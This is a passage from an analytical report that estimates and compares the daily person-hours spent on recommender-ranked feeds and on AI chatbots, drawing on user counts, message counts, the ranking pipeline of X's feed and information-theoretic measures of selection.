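Chatbot companies rarely publish daily user counts. They give weekly or monthly counts, which can make a service look several times larger. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 10 use it every day, 30 use it once a week and 60 use it once a month. Its monthly count would be 100 and its weekly count about 54, but only about 16 people would use it on an average day.

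| Users | How often | Counted on an average day | Counted in an average week | Counted in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | Once a week | 4.3 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | Once a month | 2 | 14 | 60 |
| Total: 100 | | 16.3 | 54 | 100 |

The company can truthfully report 16, 54 or 100 users. A daily count includes nearly all the users of a messaging app that people open every morning, but it misses most users of a chatbot that people consult only when they need it. A company also has reason to keep the same measure for years, because switching to a less flattering one would look like a decline.

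Counts over different periods still allow some comparisons, because a service can't have more users in a day than in the week containing it, or more in a week than in the month containing it. Meta's 3.64 billion daily people would therefore still outnumber ChatGPT's weekly users if both companies reported weekly. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* contrasts ChatGPT's time with Facebook's eight and a half years. But Facebook's billion, in October 2012, was a monthly count, so Facebook would have taken longer to reach a billion weekly users.

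### ChatGPT's billion

In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. In the research data described in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI counts users as active if they have sent a message in the past seven days. Those data cover individual plans and exclude users under 18. The company's headline counts usually appear without a definition, so they may well include teenagers and accounts paid for by employers.

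At the end of July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* that its "models" reached more than one billion active users. Those models also run products other than ChatGPT, and TechSpot noted that the company had not specified whether the count was weekly or monthly. OpenAI did not attribute more than 1 billion weekly users to ChatGPT itself until August 31, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post about the growth of its advertising business.

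OpenAI had reason to announce a billion users, by some measure, as soon as it could. It had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but the press reported in late July 2026 that it would be seven months late (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026).

Round numbers like these are a poor measure of growth. ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already giving a figure of 1.2 billion on September 29. Taken literally, these figures mean that ChatGPT gained 200 million users in September and hardly any in the next two months. More likely, "more than 1 billion" in August meant something like 1.1 billion, and ChatGPT has not yet reached the next number OpenAI wants to announce.

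Estimating hours requires a count of daily users. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that the company's daily and weekly user counts both kept reaching record highs, but it gives no daily number. Each weekly user is active on at least one day out of seven, so the average day has at least 1.2 billion ÷ 7, or about 170 million users, and at most 1.2 billion. If people spent 15 minutes on each day they used ChatGPT, the total would be between 43 million and 300 million person-hours a day.

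### Gemini, Meta AI and Doubao

Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. ChatGPT had about as many weekly users, so it was probably well ahead if both are counted the same way. Meta announced in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. The assistant is built into the search bars of WhatsApp and Instagram, so some of those users may only have been looking for a friend's account. Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, reportedly passed 100 million daily users at the end of 2025. A chatbot with 100 million daily users could get more use than one with several hundred million monthly users, depending on how often the monthly users return.

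Adding these counts together would overstate the number of users, because many people use two or three chatbots. In October 2025, Meltwater and We Are Social concluded that well over 1 billion people, and possibly 1.5 billion, used standalone AI services each month. Google's AI summaries in search already reached more than 2 billion people a month. Most of them had gone to Google to search, and the count does not show how many read the summary.

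### Turning messages into hours

OpenAI has also published counts of messages, which measure use more directly than counts of users. People sent ChatGPT more than 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and academic researchers. The paper covers only consumer plans, as OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* notes, so its count excludes messages from company accounts. Half a year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the number at about 1 billion, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*.

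If each message takes one minute of a person's time, 2.6 billion messages a day take about 43 million person-hours, or about 87 million at two minutes each. That time includes typing the message, waiting for the reply, reading it and perhaps thinking about it, but the message count doesn't measure how long any of these take.

Ana's question about her lease took two minutes. Answering "yes" to a follow-up question takes two seconds, while pasting in a contract and studying the reply may take a quarter of an hour. A small share of long messages can take up most of the total time. If 90% of messages take half a minute and 10% take ten minutes, the average is 1.45 minutes, and the long messages account for more than two thirds of the time. An error in the estimated share of long messages would therefore affect the total far more than an error in the estimated length of a typical message.

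Pictures and speech make the conversion harder. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia accounted for 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026. By November, ChatGPT's users were making 1.5 billion images a week, and 250 million people a week were speaking to it, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. A request for an image might take ten seconds to type, and the user can do something else while waiting. In a spoken conversation, a person might produce a dozen short messages in the time it takes to type one long one. The voice figure also includes dictation as well as live conversation.

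Token counts would be an even worse measure of attention. Within OpenAI, the company's coding agent, Codex, accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens, and hardly anybody reads most of that text.

The 2.6 billion messages figure is also well out of date, and OpenAI does not seem to have replaced it. One way to update it is to assume that the average user still sends as many messages as before. In July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, people sent about 18 billion messages a week, according to Panto. That is about 3.7 messages per user per day. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day, taking 73 million person-hours at one minute per message or 147 million at two.

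The rate may well have risen. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The data cover accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the beginning of May 2026, with activity recorded until the end of May. Only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks could have reached six months, so the 50% describes a fairly narrow group. ChatGPT has also had hundreds of millions of new users, who pull the average down.

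Fry put ChatGPT's "search-like" queries at about 20% of Google's volume. TechRadar gives Google's volume in 2025 as roughly 14 billion searches a day, so ChatGPT would receive about 2.8 billion search-like queries a day, more than all the messages people sent it daily in June 2025. In the working paper, 49% of messages asked for information or advice. If that share still holds and includes all the search-like queries, people now send ChatGPT at least 5.7 billion messages a day. At one to two minutes each, these would take 95 to 190 million person-hours. This is weak evidence because it relies on OpenAI's own definition of "search-like", but it suggests that 4.4 billion messages is more likely too low than too high.

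### What OpenAI discloses about teenagers

In October 2026 OpenAI published figures on how long teens use ChatGPT. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

The 2% refers to people who use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, not everyone who spends more than three hours a day on it. A teenager who talks to it for two hours after school and two more at night would not be counted. It is also unclear from the story whether fewer than 2% pass three hours straight on a given day or over some longer period.

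An average can hide heavy use by a small group. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would contribute 3.6 minutes to the average, about a quarter of a 15-minute average. As with the survey and panel averages, it also matters whether the 15 minutes cover every teenager with an account or only those who opened ChatGPT that day.

OpenAI benefits from a high number when it tells advertisers how many people use ChatGPT, but a low number looks better when it reports how much teenagers use it. Two months earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, to settle claims that it had designed the apps to addict children. The average may still be accurate, but OpenAI had more reason to publish minutes for teenagers than for adults.

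OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to compare these conversations with equally long ones in which no reminder appeared.

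## Estimating total hours per day on each side

According to Sensor Tower's phone estimates, people worldwide spent about 6.8 billion hours a day in social media apps in 2025 and 0.13 billion in generative AI apps, a ratio of about 52 to 1. On American desktops the ratio is about 9 to 1, based on the shares of time that Lazer and colleagues found.

Across all devices, US adults spend about six times as long on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as on generative AI. EMARKETER puts daily use at 38 minutes for Facebook and Instagram combined and 18 for TikTok. It puts YouTube at 35 minutes in 2023, rising to 44 by 2027. Linear interpolation gives about 42 minutes for YouTube in 2026, which brings the total to 98 minutes, compared with 16 for generative AI. EMARKETER describes the TikTok figure as time spent by "users", but it is believable only as an average over all adults, including those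 who never open the app.

The court in *FTC v. Meta* put Meta's share of time at around 30% in a market made up of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and a small network called MeWe, which provides a rough check on the 98 minutes. If Meta's 38 minutes are 30% of the total, the total is 127 minutes and the ratio is 8 to 1.

### Why the simple ratios differ

The phone ratio depends heavily on the year. If social media use grew by another 5%, people spent about 1.3 trillion hours on it in the first half of 2026. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projects 36 billion hours for generative AI apps over the same period. On these figures, the ratio fell from 52 to 36.

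Sensor Tower reports 23 billion hours on generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026, or about 256 million hours a day, compared with 199 million in apps. Including websites on both sides lowers the worldwide ratio to about 18.

Differences between countries account for most of the remaining gap. Averaged over everyone on Earth, Sensor Tower's app and web hours come to about 3.3 minutes a day on generative AI and 52 minutes on social media apps. American adults spend 16 minutes on generative AI and 98 on social media. That is about five times the world average for generative AI but only about twice the average for social media, so American figures are a poor guide to the worldwide ratio.

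Including messaging apps also raises the ratio. EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025* gives 3.381 trillion hours for social media and messaging apps together. Dividing that by 48 billion hours gives a ratio of 70 to 1, but people spent the extra 0.9 trillion hours on WhatsApp and similar apps, where they mostly read messages from friends and relatives.

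### How much platform time is ranked

Sensor Tower already counts messaging apps separately, so the estimate still needs correcting only for messaging inside Instagram or TikTok and for direct navigation, such as typing in a channel's name. Platforms rarely publish the share of time spent on either. The best recent evidence is the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *FTC v. Meta*, which draws on internal documents and testimony.

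More than 70% of time on TikTok goes to the For You page, the feed that an algorithm assembles for each user. The rest goes to other parts of the app, including private messages, searches and profiles. Algorithms also rank some of this content, so 70% is a minimum for the share of TikTok time that passes through recommender systems.

For Facebook and Instagram, the opinion instead gives the share of time that Americans spend on friends' content, which was 17% on Facebook and 7% on Instagram in January 2025, according to Meta's own breakdowns. Subtracting these figures from 100% would not give the ranked share, because friends' posts in the feed are ranked too.

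The shares differ when measured by posts instead of minutes. According to testimony at the trial, fewer than 15% of the posts people see in Facebook's Feed are original posts by friends. One of Meta's documents puts the figure at 25%, which the court suggests may include posts that friends reshare. On Instagram's Feed, the share is 5%.

Facebook and Instagram are both moving quickly toward recommended video. Between early 2023 and January 2025, the share of time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, which implies that it started at roughly 22% and 11%. Over the same period, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. Reels are now the most used part of both apps.

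The ranking system may not be the main cause of this shift. An internal Instagram presentation described ranking as an unlikely cause of the shrinking share of friends' posts and cited a shortage of such posts instead. People now share more by private message and post less publicly.

Estimates of the ranked share elsewhere often rely on two older company claims. At the CES trade show in January 2018, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that recommendations drive 70% of viewing on the platform. In a 2015 paper, Netflix executives Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote that the company's recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of hours streamed and that search accounted for the rest.

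Both claims are many years old, and outsiders could not check either. They also credit the recommender generously. For example, Netflix's home screen consists of recommended rows, so a viewer who opens the app to continue a series and finds it in the first row may count toward the 80%. Still, the two claims and TikTok's figure all fall between 70% and 80%. A range of 70% to 90%, centered on 80%, seems reasonable for social and video platforms in general. The estimate includes advertisements, because Meta also selects those partly by how likely each user is to be interested.

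### The recommender total

The estimate below is for the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures for both sides. It is in billions of person-hours a day.

| Where the time goes | Low | Middle | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media apps, without Chinese Android | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.1 billion hours, give or take 10%; 70%, 80% or 90% ranked |
| Short-video apps on Chinese Android | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Douyin has one, two or three times Kuaishou's hours; three quarters of use is on Android; same ranked shares |
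| YouTube on televisions | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 billion hours of playback; one viewer per screen, or 1.5 in the high case; same ranked shares |
| Social media websites | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | A quarter of all web time, or half that in the low case; same ranked shares |
| Streaming and shopping | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Mostly guesswork |
| **Total** | **6.7** | **9.7** | **13.4** | |

The 7.1 billion hours figure is Sensor Tower's 2025 figure plus 5% for growth. The 10% margin is about the size of the revision Sensor Tower later made to one of its AI estimates. This margin may be too small, because nobody outside the company can check how accurate its estimates are.

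The phone figures have a large gap for China. Kuaishou's main app alone accounts for about 930 million hours a day. Douyin is bigger, but no total for its hours has been published, so we have to assume how they compare with Kuaishou's. Assuming three times Kuaishou's hours instead of the same number adds well over a billion hours a day, which is more than people spend with chatbots under any assumption below.

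The middle estimate for websites multiplies Sensor Tower's figure of 1.6 trillion hours of web use in 2025, about 4.4 billion a day, by the share of American desktop time spent on social media. People in other countries may use the web quite differently, so the low estimate halves that share.

The figures for streaming and shopping are the weakest. Sensor Tower ranks both categories between AI assistants and messaging apps by time spent on phones. People spend about 37 billion hours a year on assistants and 0.9 trillion on messaging, so streaming and shopping must each take between 0.1 and 2.4 billion hours a day. This wide range leaves out streaming on televisions, and Netflix alone had 140 million hours of viewing a day in 2017. For everything people pick from ranked rows or lists on these services, the middle value of 0.6 billion hours a day is a guess, but the total would not change much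 if that value were 0.3 or 1 billion.

The total excludes music. Music apps rank just above AI assistants, so they account for at least another 0.1 billion hours a day on phones. The total also excludes ordinary television channels, because a broadcaster's schedule is the same for every viewer and no recommender selects it.

Surveys provide a rough check. Respondents report spending 2.5 hours a day on social and video platforms, which would total 12.5 billion hours across 5 billion people. This is above the middle estimate but within the range, and it probably includes a good deal of messaging. The middle estimate is about four times the 2.4 billion hours that Vendrov and Nixon used in 2019. Much of the difference comes from services they left out, so it doesn't measure growth.

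### The chatbot total

The hours on the chatbot side are in millions a day, also for the first half of 2026.

| Where the time goes | Low | Middle | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 150 | 180 | 220 | 199 million hours; assistants only, all conversation, or everything plus 10% |
| Websites | 30 | 90 | 260 | Similarweb, a midpoint, or Sensor Tower |
| Workplace tools not counted above | 0 | 40 | 100 | See below |
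| Assistants and summaries in other products | 10 | 30 | 100 | See below |
| Chatbots on Chinese Android | 10 | 20 | 50 | Doubao's 100 million daily users, at 5, 10 or 30 minutes each |
| **Total** | **200** | **360** | **730** | |

Websites are the largest source of uncertainty. Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, counts far fewer hours on them than Sensor Tower. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives an average of 9.5 billion visits a month to generative AI sites between June 2025 and May 2026. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses the same firm's data to put the average visit at a little over 5.5 minutes in early 2026. Multiplying the two gives:

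9.5 billion visits × 12 ÷ 365 × 5.5 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 29 million hours a day

Sensor Tower's 256 million is nearly nine times as much. Sensor Tower counts more than twice as many visits, perhaps because it covers more sites and a slightly later period. Its visits also last almost four times as long. Visits to ChatGPT are longer than average in Similarweb's data too, but Similarweb put them at only 425 seconds (about 7 minutes) in 2025. Tabs left open may explain part of the difference, if the two firms treat them differently.

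OpenAI's message counts help narrow the range. At one or two minutes per message, people would spend 73 million to 190 million hours a day on ChatGPT across all devices. ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Huang, and at 215 minutes a month each, they would spend about 119 million hours a day in the app. That would leave at most about 70 million hours for the website, so Sensor Tower's web figure could be right only if messages took much longer than two minutes each.

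Similarweb's figure looks too low, though. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that time on ChatGPT's website rose by 21.7 billion hours in one year, apparently based on Sensor Tower's data. That increase alone averages 59 million hours a day. The middle estimate of 90 million hours a day for all chatbot sites is the geometric mean of the two firms' figures, so it is about three times the lower figure and a third of the higher.

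The app and website figures already include some workplace use, but they may miss time spent with assistants built into office software, coding tools and company systems. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) describe a nationally representative US survey they have run every quarter since 2024. Among other things, it measures the share of work hours in which people had help from generative AI. That share has trended steadily upward, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

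If 160 million Americans work an average of 34 hours a week, 1% of American work hours is about 8 million hours a day. The middle value of 40 million hours would then equal 5% of American work hours, or a smaller share in the US plus some hours in other countries. However, assisted hours include time spent working without the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes for 50 minutes has had help for an hour but used the chatbot for perhaps five minutes.

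The middle estimate for assistants inside other products starts with one minute a day for each of Meta AI's billion monthly users, or 17 million hours. It adds 12 million hours for Google's AI summaries, assuming they appear above 30% of 14 billion daily searches and people read each for 10 seconds. The 30% is a British figure, and both durations are guesses. With four minutes a day and 30 seconds per summary, the row would total about 100 million hours.

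### Totals under the three meanings of "mediated"

The middle estimates give a ratio of about 27 recommender hours to 1 chatbot hour. The ratio falls to 9 to 1 with the low recommender total and the high chatbot total, and rises to 67 to 1 with the high recommender total and the low chatbot total. Either extreme would require nearly every assumption to be wrong in a way that pushes the ratio in the same direction. Some errors would also partly cancel out, since if Sensor Tower overestimates all app use, for example, both totals are too high and the ratio changes little.

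These ratios use the broadest meaning of "mediated". The table adds the two narrower ones, again in billions of person-hours a day.

| What counts | Recommender systems: low, middle, high | Conversational AI: low, middle, high | Ratio of middle values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time on ranked or generated material | 6.7, 9.7, 13.4 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.73 | 27 |
| Only material from accounts the user does not follow | 2.7, 5.8, 10.0 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.73 | 16 |
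| Only time people would not otherwise have spent | 0.3, 1.5, 4.3 | About −0.6 to 0.4 | None |

The middle row assumes that 40%, 60% or 75% of ranked time goes to accounts the user does not follow. The low value is close to Meta's figure for Facebook's Feed in the United States, where recommended posts get 36.6% of views. The share is probably higher on TikTok and Instagram Reels, although TikTok's For You page also includes some followed accounts. YouTube's share is unknown, and many of its recommendations come from channels the viewer already subscribes to.

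For the strictest meaning, the estimate assumes that ranking accounts for 5%, 15% or 32% of ranked time. The high value comes from an experiment described in the *FTC v. Meta* opinion, in which Meta introduced Reels to most Instagram users but withheld them from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram. That is 148 minutes for every 100 in the control group, so 48 of every 148 minutes, or 32%, depended on Reels.

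This experiment removed a whole product, though, and the control group still had a ranked feed. Another of Meta's experiments suggests that changing the mix within a feed affects time spent much less. Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' posts and others 20% fewer, and time spent was virtually unchanged in both groups. Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one is a better test of ranking. Experiments have measured how much less time people spend after that switch, but only on one or two apps at a time.

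The time lost on one app also overstates the time lost across all recommenders, as TikTok's brief shutdown suggested. The low value of 5% allows for the possibility that, if one company switched off ranking, most of the lost minutes would move to its competitors.

Chatbots have no comparable figure, because they can save people more time than they take. Taken literally, Blank and colleagues' estimate of a 76% to 176% gain in efficiency means that an hour of productive tasks with ChatGPT replaces 1.76 to 2.76 hours without it. If that applied to all 360 million hours, chatbots would reduce the time people spend on these tasks by a net 270 to 630 million hours a day. If instead no conversation replaced other work, as is presumably true of many chats with companion characters, chatbots would add 360 million hours a day. A ratio between the two sides makes no sense when the chatbot figure could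 be negative. These figures also exclude whatever people do with the time they save.

### What constant growth would imply

If time in generative AI apps kept growing 3.6-fold a year, as it did in 2025, and time in social media apps kept growing by 5%, the gap would shrink by a factor of 3.6 ÷ 1.05, or about 3.4, every year. A 52-fold gap would then close in a little over three years:

ln 52 ÷ ln 3.43 ≈ 3.2 years

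If time spent in AI apps kept growing at the same rate, it would match time spent in social media apps by late 2028, at about 2.9 trillion hours a year each. Another year of that growth would take AI apps to more than 10 trillion hours, twice the time people spent in all mobile apps in 2025. The growth rate has already fallen, as it had to at some point.

The yearly totals don't show how quickly use grew. The Express Tribune's *GenAI apps double revenue to $1.87 billion, hit 1.7b downloads in 2025* gives Sensor Tower's estimate of 8.5 billion hours spent in generative AI apps in the second half of 2024. Together with the yearly totals and the newer half-year figures, this is enough to calculate the remaining half-year figures.

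| Period | Hours in generative AI apps | Growth over the previous half-year |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 4.8 billion | |
| Second half of 2024 | 8.5 billion | 77% |
| First half of 2025 | 17.2 billion | 102% |
| Second half of 2025 | 30.8 billion | 79% |
| First half of 2026 | 36 billion (projected) | 17% |

The table combines estimates from different reports, so the exact percentages are unreliable. With Sensor Tower's unrevised figure for the first half of 2025, for example, growth in that period would be 84%. But a revision of that size would not explain a drop from 79% to 17%. In March 2026, Greider (2026) wrote in *Why AI Leaders Are So Focused On Image Generation*, on Sensor Tower's blog, that the rate of growth "just keeps increasing", but the company's projection three months later implied a falling rate.

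Use of generative AI websites has grown more slowly than use of apps. Sensor Tower reports that time on the websites rose by 41% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and visits by 28%. Similarweb reports a 70% rise in visits, so the firms disagree about growth as well as levels. By Sensor Tower's figures, total time on apps and websites combined rose by about 65% in a year.

The date at which the two sides would meet depends almost entirely on which rate is extended:

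| Growth in AI time per year | Starting ratio | Years until equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (apps, 2025) | 52 | 3 |
| 2.1-fold (apps, year to the first half of 2026) | 36 | 5 |
| 1.65-fold (apps and websites) | 27 | 7 |
| 1.37-fold (apps, latest half-year repeated) | 36 | 14 |

None of these is a forecast, because growth could speed up again if chatbots reached billions more people or if existing users started talking to them for hours a day. Agents could slow it by completing more work for each minute of a person's attention. Growth rates are also a poor guide to the size of the gap in hours. Based on the gains EMARKETER reports for 2025, social media apps' lead over AI assistants grew by 78 billion hours that year.

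It is safer to project the chatbot total only from the first half of 2026 to December, which gives 440 to 500 million hours a day, depending on whether growth continues at the rate of the latest half-year or of the whole past year. If time on feeds keeps growing at 5% a year, the broadest ratio in late 2026 would be between 20 and 23 to 1.

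## Counting ranking decisions and chatbot replies

People spend about twenty times as many hours on recommender systems as on conversational AI, but hours don't measure how much choosing the software does in that time. Counting decisions is an alternative, though the result depends on what counts as one decision. For Ana, an invented user, one count has her short-video app making nine times as many decisions in a day as her chatbot, while another has the chatbot making about two thousand times as many as the app.

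### One feed request on X

In 2023, Twitter, now X, described how its For You feed handles a request from start to finish. It said users published about 500 million posts a day. For each request, the system pulled about 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions of posts. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimated ten probabilities for each candidate, such as the chance of a like, a repost or a reply. The system scored and sorted the posts much as Facebook's does, and mixed in ads.

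This process ran about 5 billion times a day, and Twitter served more than 150 billion posts a day. That comes to about 30 posts per run, or fewer if the 150 billion includes posts that people found through search or on profiles.

X's For You feed now uses a transformer adapted from Grok-1. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the description published with the new code, lists the stages of a request but not the number of candidates at each. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a larger release on August 13 added the working weights and the filtering code. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the code with the help of AI, supplies most of the missing numbers.

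Suppose Ana opens X. The software loads her recent activity and the list of accounts she follows. One component returns recent posts from those accounts. Another represents Ana and each available post as a list of numbers, and retrieves the strangers' posts whose numbers best match hers. Together they supply a few thousand candidate posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts by people she has blocked.

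For each remaining candidate, the model makes about sixty predictions, including the chance that Ana will copy the link and the number of seconds she will look at the post. The software combines these into one weighted score, as Facebook's does, and then lowers some of the scores. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, while posts by strangers keep 75%. If a friend has two posts that score 8 each and a stranger has one that scores 9, the friend's posts end up with 8 and 5 and the stranger's with 6.75, so the stranger's post ranks between the friend's two.

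The scores don't determine every position, because the software can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around position 15 or 16. It selects 50 posts in all, to allow for some failing a final check for spam, violence and similar problems, and sends Ana 35.

| Per request | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | About 1,500 | A few thousand |
| Predictions per candidate | 10 | About 60 |
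| Predictions in total | 15,000 | 180,000, if 3,000 candidates pass the filters |
| Posts sent to the user | About 30 | 35 |

By these figures, the number of predictions per request grew about twelvefold in three years, while the number of posts people received barely changed. xAI's May 2026 description lists 15 predictions per candidate, but the blogger nisalrenuja (2026), in *X For You Feed Algorithm*, counted 22 in the code of the same release.

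The system also changes from month to month. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that a December release began checking the top 200 posts for labels that mark attempts to fish for replies, shares or clicks. A labeled post may lose the points it would have earned for predicted replies, but the penalty may not be active yet because one switch is missing from the public code.

### One session, several counts

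The number of ranking decisions X made each day in 2023 depends on what counts as a decision. The total was 5 billion counting each request, 150 billion counting each post served, 7.5 trillion counting each candidate scored, and 75 trillion counting each prediction. The largest figure is 15,000 times the smallest for the same feeds.

Counting requests can overstate the number of ranking decisions, because a request does not always lead to new ranking. After scoring a feed, X's software stores up to 750 of the scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 of them are available, the software uses the stored scores instead of running the model again. It can reuse them because each post's score depends only on the user and the post, not on the other posts in the batch. Someone who refreshes ten times in two minutes makes ten requests but may cause only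 one round of scoring.

The number of scored candidates depends on what counts as scoring. Rojas (2026), in *Explore tab sorting narrows 1,500 candidate posts down to just 100*, reported from Meta's documentation that the software behind Instagram's Explore page narrows 1,500 candidates to 100 before the main ranking begins. Each visit therefore involves 1,500 scored candidates if the early cut counts, and 100 if it does not. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) reports that about 500 items, out of potentially millions, typically reach the ranking stage, which matches the figure for Facebook's Feed.

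Ads go through a separate system, and ad candidates could outnumber all others. In 2019, Twitter's *SplitNet architecture for ad candidate ranking* reported that the company evaluated hundreds of thousands of possible ads for each ad request. Choosing one ad could thus involve more candidates than ranking posts for a hundred feeds, although most of those ads would have been dropped in a first round that used less computation.

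Slots are closer to what people see, but they don't all get equal attention. By the usual logarithmic weights, all 35 posts in Ana's feed together get about ten times the attention of the top post. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest giving full weight to every item up to a cutoff for a handful of recommendations on one screen, or for a generated block of text that people presumably read in full. That rule fits short videos better than a list of posts, because each video fills the screen.

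Ana watches 90 short videos in half an hour. Suppose her app fetches ten videos at a time and scores 1,500 candidates for each batch. It then handles 9 requests, fills 90 slots and scores 13,500 candidates. If it fetched five videos at a time instead, it would handle 18 requests and score 27,000 candidates, but Ana would still see 90 videos.

To write a 300-token reply, a chatbot's model chooses 300 tokens, one after another. For each choice it scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds about 100,000, so it scores about 30 million options in total.

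| What counts as a decision | Short-video app | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A request or a reply | 9 | 1 |
| A video shown or a token written | 90 | 300 |
| An option scored | 13,500 | 30 million |

The app's count is nine times the chatbot's in the top row, and the chatbot's is about 2,200 times the app's in the bottom row. However, the bottom row compares very different operations. A recommender's model processes information about each candidate separately, while a language model produces all 100,000 probabilities in one pass, and nearly all of them are close to zero.

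Tokens are also an arbitrary unit, because a program that split words differently would make more or fewer choices to produce the same sentence. Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may never read it. If Ana's chatbot produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its 300-token reply, it made 3,300 choices, and she saw fewer than a tenth of them if she read only the reply.

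The same problem affects worldwide totals. The average user of Kuaishou's main app spends 134 minutes a day on it, enough for about 400 videos of 20 seconds each. With Ana's batch size and pool, that would mean 40 requests and 60,000 scored candidates a day. For 416 million daily users, the totals would be about 17 billion requests, 167 billion videos and 25 trillion scored candidates. Of these figures, only the minutes and the number of users come from the company.

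If ChatGPT answers about 4.4 billion messages a day, as estimated earlier, it writes almost as many replies a day as the number of times X ranked a feed each day in 2023. At 300 tokens per reply, it writes 1.3 trillion tokens a day, over six times the number of daily views on YouTube Shorts. The total would be 440 billion at 100 tokens per reply and 4.4 trillion at 1,000. A company's own token total would be a poor substitute because it includes the output of coding agents.

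### Bits of selection

Counting decisions treats a choice between two options the same as a choice among a million. Bits of selection take the number of options into account. If all the options are equally likely, picking one of them takes a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of how many there are. Picking one of two takes 1 bit, one of four takes 2, and one of 1,500 takes

log₂ 1,500 ≈ 10.6 bits

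Filling ten slots in order takes slightly less than ten times as much, because each choice leaves one fewer candidate for the next:

log₂(1,500 × 1,499 × … × 1,491) ≈ 105 bits

The number of bits also depends on the unit being counted. If the order of the ten posts doesn't matter, the figure is 84 bits, because they can appear in about 3.6 million orders. A complete ordering of all 1,500 candidates would take about 13,700 bits, nearly all of which would describe the order of posts that Ana never reaches.

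The number of bits also depends on the starting pool. Picking one post from the 500 million that people wrote on Twitter each day in 2023 takes 28.9 bits. Cutting the pool to 1,500 candidates accounts for 18.3 of those bits, and choosing among the candidates accounts for the other 10.6. By this measure, the simple early stages did more of the selecting than the large ranking model.

However, the software did not do all of this selection. In 2023, posts from followed accounts made up half of the average For You feed. If the accounts Ana followed wrote 2,000 posts that day, her choice of whom to follow had already cut 500 million posts to 2,000, which is 17.9 bits. Picking the top post from those 2,000 takes only another 11 bits.

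These figures are upper limits because they assume that all options are equally likely. Suppose a close friend's post takes the top position half the time, and the other 1,499 candidates share the rest equally. Learning which post came first then provides 6.3 bits on average instead of 10.6. Seeing a popular post that was going to be near the top of almost everyone's feed provides even fewer bits.

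For chatbots the gap between the ceiling and the real figure is much wider. A 300-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a ceiling of

300 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 4,980 bits

This calculation treats every sequence of 300 tokens as equally likely, although almost all are gibberish. In real text, the words so far usually leave few plausible continuations. After "The landlord must return the", the next word is very probably "deposit". If one token has a 90% chance at each step and ten others have 1% each, a step provides only 0.8 bits on average. The whole reply contains about 240 bits, a twentieth of the ceiling.

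Even 240 bits overstates how much the replies differ in meaning. "You shouldn't sign this" and "I would not sign this" give the same advice in different tokens. If, in 99 of 100 attempts, the chatbot would have advised Ana not to sign, nearly all of the 240 bits come from differences in wording.

If Ana got the same reply every time she asked her question, that reply would contain zero bits by this calculation, even if it was the answer she needed. The calculation measures how much the replies to one question vary, and leaves out how much a reply depends on the question. Ana's reply was specific to her mostly because of the lease she had asked about.

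### Picking the best of n

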